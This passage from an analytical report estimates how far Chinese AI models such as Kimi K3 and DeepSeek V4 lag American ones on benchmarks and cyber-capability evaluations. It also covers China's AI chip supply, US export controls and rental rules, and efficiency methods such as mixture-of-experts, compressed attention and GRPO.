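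A model's overall lag can hide a large gap in a particular skill. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights came out, but it performed far below the leading American models in the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built around 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for every stage it reaches. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target.

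The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against 76.2 for the leading American models and 24.4 for GLM-5.2. It suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution in 41 attempts, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 took over the whole network once in ten attempts, which GLM-5.2 had not done. The two best American models succeeded six and seven times.

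A gap this wide in scores can reflect a fairly short lag in time, because hacking ability sometimes jumps. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2. That suggests Kimi K3 was perhaps five months behind in July, or a little less, but the April jumps fell within those months and widened the gap in scores.

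The result is also preliminary, because Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based on one benchmark about one piece of software. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them. Still, a separate test by the security company Irregular had a similar outcome. Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2 but solved nothing in the hardest set, according to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

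### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test matters more than anything else. These are the lags for individual models:

| Model | On public indexes or the developer's own tests | CAISI, overall | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | about 2 months (DeepSeek) | about 8 months | 5 months or more (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | about 4 months (Artificial Analysis) | about 6 months | 4 to 7 months (AISI) |
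| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days (Raschka) | none published | no figure in months |
| GLM-5.3 (mid-2026) | – | none published | 6 to 7 months (Barry) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | 64 days (Raschka) | none published | none published |

Ihle told the Hindustan Times that Chinese laboratories appear, perhaps unwittingly, to teach to the test. A developer can do this without copying any questions, by building practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark and using them for reinforcement learning. This raises the benchmark score more than it improves the model's performance on other work. American developers do it too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the practice as standard across much of the industry and says many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. It therefore makes Chinese models look closer to American ones only if Chinese developers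 do it more, and the difference between Ihle's public and private results suggests that they do.

Part of that difference may have other causes. Private tests are often harder, and an easy test can't separate two good models. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, where the best models score above 80 per cent, and 36 points behind on PortBench. Testers who want to keep their questions secret also tend to run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where small faults can lower the scores. Some private tests aren't private to every developer, since OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. These factors could make the lag on private tests look longer than it is, though CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it controlled and still found a lag of eight months.

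Indexes made from different tests can disagree about the same model. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind the frontier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) used other benchmarks in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and found that R1 was still 12 points behind OpenAI's first reasoning model. On their tests, DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI's model came out. On their current benchmarks, Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5, which would make Kimi's lag zero, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work.

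The measured lag can depend on whether a benchmark tests only what a model knows or also lets it look things up. In *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, the Korean outlet OhmyNews compared two sets of scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 36.8. When both could search the web and run code, DeepSeek was narrowly ahead, at 63.9 to 63.6.

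Many of these estimates use open-weight models as a proxy for Chinese ones, although in 2023 and much of 2024 the best open-weight models were Meta's and Chinese developers were further behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models of every kind had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For open-weight models, Epoch's average lag up to October 2025 was three months.

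The substitution caused little error in the spring of 2026. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, released on the same day as the open-weight Kimi K2.6, scored slightly lower on Epoch's index. The error may be larger now. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November as a closed preview, available only by subscription, and published no benchmark scores with it. If Qwen4-Max is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a comparison of open-weight models won't show that.

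American companies also have unreleased models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished the underlying model, Mythos, in mid-February 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Fable 5.1, but if Anthropic held Fable 5.1 back for as long as Fable 5, the lag behind what Anthropic had internally was 178 days. Chinese developers also hold models back, but probably for less time if they do less safety testing. The longer lag is the relevant one for comparing what the two sides can build with their chips, while the lag between releases matters more to customers and anyone defending a network.

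### Is CAISI's estimate fair?

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is the longest of the recent official estimates, and its method has weak points. CAISI gave five fields equal weight, although hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each. V4 did badly on those two benchmarks, which made up 40 per cent of the result, and well on the three mathematics contests, which together made up 20 per cent. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking tasks and estimated V4's score on the rest.

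The statistical model is also limited because it uses a single level of ability for each AI model, across skills as different as contest mathematics and breaking into computers. V4's results were uneven across skills, so its overall score depends heavily on the mix of tests. CAISI's July tests of GLM-5.2 left out abstract reasoning, and that change may account for some of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six.

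CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. A long lag makes the controls look effective.

Much of this criticism can be answered. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which scores to publish. CAISI also gave all the models the same budgets and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests it used Z.ai's recommended prompt, which raised the scores by 5 to 10 per cent. It reported that GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind in hacking, which it would have had little reason to publicise if it wanted to exaggerate the gap. Ihle, who has no connection with American export policy, found a similar lag on private tests. The eight-month estimate may be somewhat too long for V4, but DeepSeek's figure of two months is much less believable.

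### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Chinese developers had no comparable model. That November, Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, scored 117 on Epoch's index, below the original GPT-4's 126. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. R1 followed a few weeks later and reduced the lag to about four months on Raschka's measure.

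The trend since then is less clear. In Ihle's analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and then grew until the spring of 2026. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models rose only from three months to four. The gap in hacking shrank, and according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the gap across the skills it covers narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

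Cloutier and colleagues divide the period into three eras, of early scaling, reasoning and agents. They find that in each era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the closed model that began it. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The trend rests on three data points, and the researchers chose the eras, models and tests themselves. Their measure also counts only the time an open model takes to match the first leader of an era, however far the frontier has moved by then.

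The boldest claims about Chinese progress came in the summer of 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, putting the model at least four months behind and most likely six, and closer in post-training than in pretraining. Kimi K3 did poorly in the hacking tests, which supports his caution about judging it by its strengths. A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox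 browser, had estimated the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the release-day lag to 64 days, the shortest Raschka lists. But Claude Fable 5.2 came out just afterward. At about the same time, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its other main ranking, the Intelligence Index, so that developers could not train on most of the questions, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Tom's Hardware gives Fable 5.2 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 on the new version, while EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi only 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The new American model and the new questions arrived too close together to tell how much each contributed to the gap. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months,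 depending on how well the latest restrictions on chips and distillation work.

By early December 2026, none of CAISI, AISI and Epoch appeared to have published a lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro or Qwen4-Max. If hidden tests add as much to Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag as they did for earlier Chinese models, it would grow from 93 days to roughly four and a half to six months. This is an extrapolation, and a good result on PortBench could overturn it. It is still well short of the 12 to 18 months in the leaked DeepSeek minutes. Getting to 12 months would require taking CAISI's eight-month lag for DeepSeek's own V4 and adding about four months for models that American companies had built but not yet released.

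## How much compute Chinese developers have, and how they could get more

Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier with a small share of the world's AI chips. Estimates of that share are rough because Chinese companies disclose little about their hardware and nobody has a full record of smuggled or rented chips. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. This measure leaves out memory and software, which can matter as much as speed.

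ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the spring of 2026, adds up the chips source by source and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
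| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The world had about 20 million at the time, so China could use roughly a seventh of them.

A companion piece, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, reached the same total by a different method. Nick Corvino estimated that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. If deployed chips are busy 55 per cent of the time, these uses require 431,000 H100s, and training requires another 128,000. Corvino then assumed that only a fifth of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. If the share were a tenth, the total would be 5.6 million, and if it were three tenths, 1.9 million. The agreement between the two pieces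 is less reassuring than it looks, because the second total depends largely on his guess about that share.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. That fits ChinaTalk's counts of legal imports and Huawei chips. Epoch also found that this share had fallen over time, but a day later it published a guess that the overall compute gap had hardly changed. Both can be true if Chinese companies made up the difference with smuggled and rented chips.

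Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14 million H100-equivalents, or five times ChinaTalk's total.

### Start-ups, Alibaba and ByteDance

Only a small part of this compute goes to training Chinese frontier models, which national totals don't show. On Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI used 1.7 million. OpenAI's share alone was about 60 per cent of ChinaTalk's total for the whole of China, where chips are also used to recommend videos and process surveillance footage. Corvino's figure of 128,000 chips for training is meant to cover every Chinese developer. OpenAI used nearly seven times as much for research and training, which took half of its compute.

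The spending figures used to compare Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai cover different periods. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, based on press reports of the company's projections. MiniMax spent $180 million in the first nine months of that year and Z.ai spent $192 million in the first six, according to the documents they filed to list their shares. If MiniMax and Z.ai kept spending at those rates for the full year, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as the two combined, 18 times as much as Z.ai and 28 times as much as MiniMax. The figure of a twentieth in the DeepSeek minutes is in the same range.

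At $2 per chip-hour, Z.ai's spending would have paid for around 22,000 H100-class chips running continuously, and MiniMax's for around 14,000. The gap has probably grown since. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is quadrupling each year.

Alibaba and ByteDance are much better supplied, but no comparable public estimates exist for them, and Epoch groups all Chinese chip buyers together. Alibaba designs its own chips through a subsidiary, T-Head, which ChinaTalk credits with 470,000 chips. These chips are weak, equivalent in total to about 70,500 H100s, and some go to other customers. ByteDance uses a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, with the American company Oracle, and the cluster's size is the biggest unknown in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute.

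The gap in individual training runs is smaller, or at least harder to see. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1, its first reasoning model. Pretraining DeepSeek's largest V4 model took about 10²⁵ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb. Epoch thinks the gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically. Final training runs are only a small part of developers' spending on research compute.

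### Chips that Chinese companies buy legally

The October 2022 rules combined two limits, one on a chip's arithmetic speed and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections to other chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 116,000 H800s before Washington closed this loophole a year later.

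Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth matters more for running finished models than for training them. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government blocked sales in April 2025. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, which understates how useful they are for running finished models. The US government lifted the block that July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

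The H200 followed a similar course. President Trump approved sales in December 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, changed the licensing rules in January. It had previously expected to refuse such licences. Under the new policy, BIS decides case by case on exports to China of chips that score below 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP) and meet a limit on memory bandwidth. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do at its peak, in trillions per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each. For an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic,

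1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP.

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed, so it qualifies. Nvidia's B300, from the newer Blackwell generation, reaches about 54,000 TPP in 4-bit arithmetic and doesn't qualify. BIS still expects to refuse licences for Chinese companies' operations outside China.

*From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026) reports that ten Chinese companies are allowed to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. This is a large concession relative to what China has, although the paper calls it marginal beside the scale of American spending. The full 750,000 chips would add more than a quarter to ChinaTalk's total for China, and one company's quota would be more than three times the number of chips Z.ai could have rented with what it spent in early 2025.

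Hardly any of those chips seem to have reached Chinese developers, mostly because the Chinese government has restricted them. In January 2026 it told customs agents to block H200s and told companies to buy them only when necessary. On 22 April Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that Nvidia had not sold any to Chinese companies. The two governments' conditions also conflict. The US requires Chinese buyers to use H200s only inside China, while the Chinese government has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware.

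Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the three months to late October 2026. But about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November because Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 a chip, those H200s would be worth $15 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion in sales. Either Nvidia booked most of them in another period or not at all, or the reported number is too high.

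On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping Hopper AI chips to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). Until then, at least for the H200, China's own industrial policy had limited access more than American law did. Beijing was apparently willing to accept slower progress in AI models to help its chipmakers.

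### Chips made in China

Huawei accounts for over three quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. In September 2026 Epoch AI forecast that Huawei would make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips that year, and that Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips. Because each Ascend is much weaker, Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's share would be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, close to the projection that Anthropic cites, and no more than 6 per cent at the edges of Epoch's range. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank cited by the Hudson Institute, estimates that Huawei's production will be only 1 to 2 per cent of American production in 2026.

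High-bandwidth memory is the tightest bottleneck. It consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese companies bought 13 million foreign stacks in late 2024, just before American controls on them took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend processors that year will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will have slower memory, which suits them to reading the prompt, the first step in answering a request. The rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

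CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly, but Epoch thinks that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

The second bottleneck is chipmaking tools. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and China can't buy them. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slow and causes more defects. Kumar and Sahu report that only about 20 per cent of the chips from SMIC's most advanced process work. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, packs about twice as many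 transistors into the same area. Huawei has also used processors that TSMC made for a front company, but it can't count on that source again.

As a result, Huawei's best chip in 2026 has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's best chip is already about seven times as fast as Huawei's, and Epoch expects it to be 17.5 times as fast in 2027. A year earlier, Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the gap had narrowed from tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Some of the contrast is because they compared 16-bit speeds. They also expected China to stay at least one generation behind, because of the same problems in manufacturing and software.

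Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia's standard unit joins 72 processors. In a system as large as Huawei's, distant chips have to share slower connections, so performance depends a lot on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

Huawei's CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. ByteDance and Tencent have planned to serve users with Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek plans to try again in 2027, training V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950. If that works, the 1.5 million Ascends of 2026 will be considerably more useful to Chinese developers than they are now.

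### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 50 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because Epoch assumes that smugglers carried more Blackwell chips.

Epoch combined two estimates of smuggled compute. For the first, it added up the known allegations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling. It guessed that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sells, and got 700,000. Both methods are imprecise, and they rely on some of the same news reports.

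Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the known allegations. In the first, US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, but allows that none may have reached China.

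Megaspeed became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive for 11 days over reports of, among other things, a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Lutnick faced criticism because the Commerce Department had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Customs data provide separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

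Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November that his research showed DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports the claim but does not give DePue's evidence. If the claim is true, these companies had better hardware than China's official supply suggests. They might have used smuggled chips, but they could also have rented Blackwells in Malaysia without importing any.

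### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" based in China. It was unclear whether this covered chips that stayed in a country such as Malaysia but ran computations for a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

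IFP projected that rented chips would provide a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk already puts the share above a third. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper end would be nearly half of the world's AI compute and is best read as a ceiling. Cloud companies could narrow the range using their customer records, but they don't publish the figures.

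These chips tend to be newer than anything Chinese companies can buy legally. ChinaTalk doubts they are much use for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and the data centre. A reader of the article objected, reasonably, that this delay shouldn't matter much for training. Nearly all the traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same data centre, and only the training data and the finished model have to travel. Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

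### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS moved against renting with a rule that it released on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. It works as follows:

1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent more than 12 million TPP of computing power. At 15,832 TPP each, that is about 750 H100s. It is only about 220 B300s.
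2. The 12 million covers everything the company uses at one data centre, or at several that share work with one another. Intermediaries count too, as do customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf.
3. Suppliers have to check who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows the chips are for a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
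4. The rule also reaches chips that are already installed. A data centre needs permission before it starts providing this much compute to a Chinese company. Those that already do so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future purchases.
5. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever the final customer is. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

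The limit is low. A pretraining run the size of Kimi K2's would take 750 H100s six months. A Chinese developer could still rent smaller clusters at several unconnected data centres to run experiments or serve customers. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

The legal basis is disputed. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it this power explicitly, and had earlier advised that computing services weren't covered. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also points to a split inside the government, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. BIS now maintains that the practice has been illegal since 2023. That claim may frighten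 data centre owners into dropping Chinese customers before the deadline, but they could also challenge it in court. The government is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue in the following year. Kress replied that it would not affect total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips. If Kress is right, some of the chips that Chinese developers lose will go to their American competitors, which will widen the gap further. Beijing has promised countermeasures without giving details.

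### Three bills in the defence package

Congress may soon write stricter limits into law. On 3 December 2026 the last of the committee leaders whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the private negotiations.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against renting such chips abroad, which could put the November rule on firmer legal ground.
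- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require some way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had warned that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but Nvidia has since said it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.
- The MATCH Act would further limit the chipmaking tools that companies like ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, then apply the controls to foreign companies directly. Negotiators softened one part of the bill, so toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

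As of 4 December none of this was law. Leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it before the president could sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one has a good chance of passing, but Nvidia and the White House got a chip bill removed from the previous year's defence bill at a late stage. This time Trump has repeatedly backed keeping Blackwell chips out of China, which removes one likely objection to the AI OVERWATCH Act.

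The MATCH Act would probably take longest to have an effect, because SMIC and CXMT can keep using the machines they have. The servicing rule could still have an effect sooner, since these machines need regular maintenance.

### Supply in 2027 and 2028

Epoch expects Nvidia's yearly output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. China's position in those years depends mostly on how much of the added output it can buy, rent or smuggle. Three scenarios cover much of the range of possible outcomes.

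In the first, the controls hold. The November rule ends large-scale renting, smuggling stops, and neither government allows H200 sales. Chinese companies keep the chips they have and add only Chinese-made ones.

In the second case, Chinese developers get around the controls. Rented chips supply a third of Chinese compute, as IFP projected before the rule, and smugglers bring in about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, close to Epoch's estimate for 2025.

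In the third scenario, chip sales to China resume. The US government licenses newer chips and the Chinese government allows them in. Chinese companies buy a tenth of Nvidia's output in both years and rent as much computing power abroad as in the second scenario.

| Scenario | Chinese compute, end of 2027 | American to Chinese | Chinese compute, end of 2028 | American to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
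| Controls hold | 4 million | 16 to 1 | 6 million | 24 to 1 |
| Controls leak | 7 million | 10 to 1 | 10 million | 14 to 1 |
| Sales reopen | 11 million | 6 to 1 | 24 million | 6 to 1 |

The ratio at the end of 2025 was about 5 to 1 on the same basis. These are rough calculations from ChinaTalk, Epoch and IFP estimates. They start from 3.4 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2026 and assume that Nvidia makes 50 million in 2027, that American companies keep their 71 per cent of the world total, and that other Chinese chipmakers together produce a third to a half as much as Huawei. They leave out new chips from Google and Amazon, and so understate the American total. They also count some rented chips on both sides.

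ChinaTalk's starting figure, and therefore every ratio in the table, could be wrong by nearly a factor of two. It is more certain that China is falling further behind, because American companies are adding chips so fast that the gap widens even when some chips get past the export controls. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, the first scenario's ratio for 2027 would fall only from 16:1 to 14:1.

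Domestic production could change this after 2028, but slowly. Epoch worked through an optimistic case in which China raises its production of high-bandwidth memory 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

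## How far better algorithms can stand in for compute

Even if chip sales to China resumed, American companies would probably still have about six times as much compute at the end of 2028. To compete before then, Chinese developers would have to get more out of each chip than their rivals do. Improving on their own past efficiency isn't enough, because the Americans improve too. What counts is the leader's advantage in effective compute:

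leader's advantage = (C_leader ÷ C_follower) × (A_leader ÷ A_follower)

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and the two start out equally efficient. If a new method triples the follower's efficiency but only doubles the leader's, the leader's advantage in effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) falls from tenfold to 6.7-fold. If the method instead multiplies the leader's efficiency by 4.5, because it works better in large training runs, the advantage grows to 15-fold.

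### Sparse experts, compressed attention and cheaper reinforcement learning

Chinese developers have saved a lot of compute by making their models sparse. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many small networks, called experts, in most of its layers, and a router sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in a layer and picks 16 for each token, alongside two shared experts that process every token, according to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026). The model therefore uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

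Training compute depends on active parameters, so K3 takes about a 27th as much compute per token as a dense model of the same size. That exaggerates the saving, because the dense model would also perform better. The fairer comparison is with a dense model that performs equally well, for which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a gain of about twofold, based on earlier research.

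Adding experts can improve a model even when compute stays the same. Moonshot gave Kimi K2 384 experts per layer, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, and kept eight active for each token. Moonshot's tests had shown that a larger pool consistently lowered prediction error, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025).

But all those parameters have to be stored in memory across many chips, and the chips lose time sending tokens to one another's experts. K3 halves this traffic by compressing each token's data from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it. The router can also overload some experts while leaving others idle. DeepSeek-V3 corrects for this in small fixed steps during training, while K3 calculates the correction directly from the spread of the router's scores, as *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains. Google researchers published the basic design in 2017, and much of the Chinese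 contribution has been to make it work with many more, smaller experts.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory. When a model generates a new token, its attention heads, which work in parallel, compare that token with every earlier one. To avoid repeating calculations, the model stores numbers called keys and values for each earlier token, with a separate set for each head. In a long conversation, these can take up much of a chip's memory. MLA instead stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, which all the heads use. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, whose keys and values would ordinarily take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. With MLA it stores 576, about a 57th as many.

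MLA therefore helps most when a model is running. It lets a developer serve more users or generate more reinforcement learning attempts per chip, but it does much less to reduce the operations in a pretraining run.

The third method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. To learn from an attempt, the training program needs to know whether it went better or worse than expected. The usual method before GRPO trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the reward. DeepSeek's researchers removed the second model in early 2024. With GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt with the group:

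advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts at a problem succeed and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes whatever led to the successes more likely. If all eight succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

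GRPO saves the memory and calculations that the second model would need. The overall saving is limited because generating attempts takes more compute than any other part of reinforcement learning, and GRPO needs several attempts at every task.

### Moonshot's 2.5-fold improvement

Moonshot claims that Kimi K3's training was 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. Efficiency here means how much a model improves for a given amount of compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

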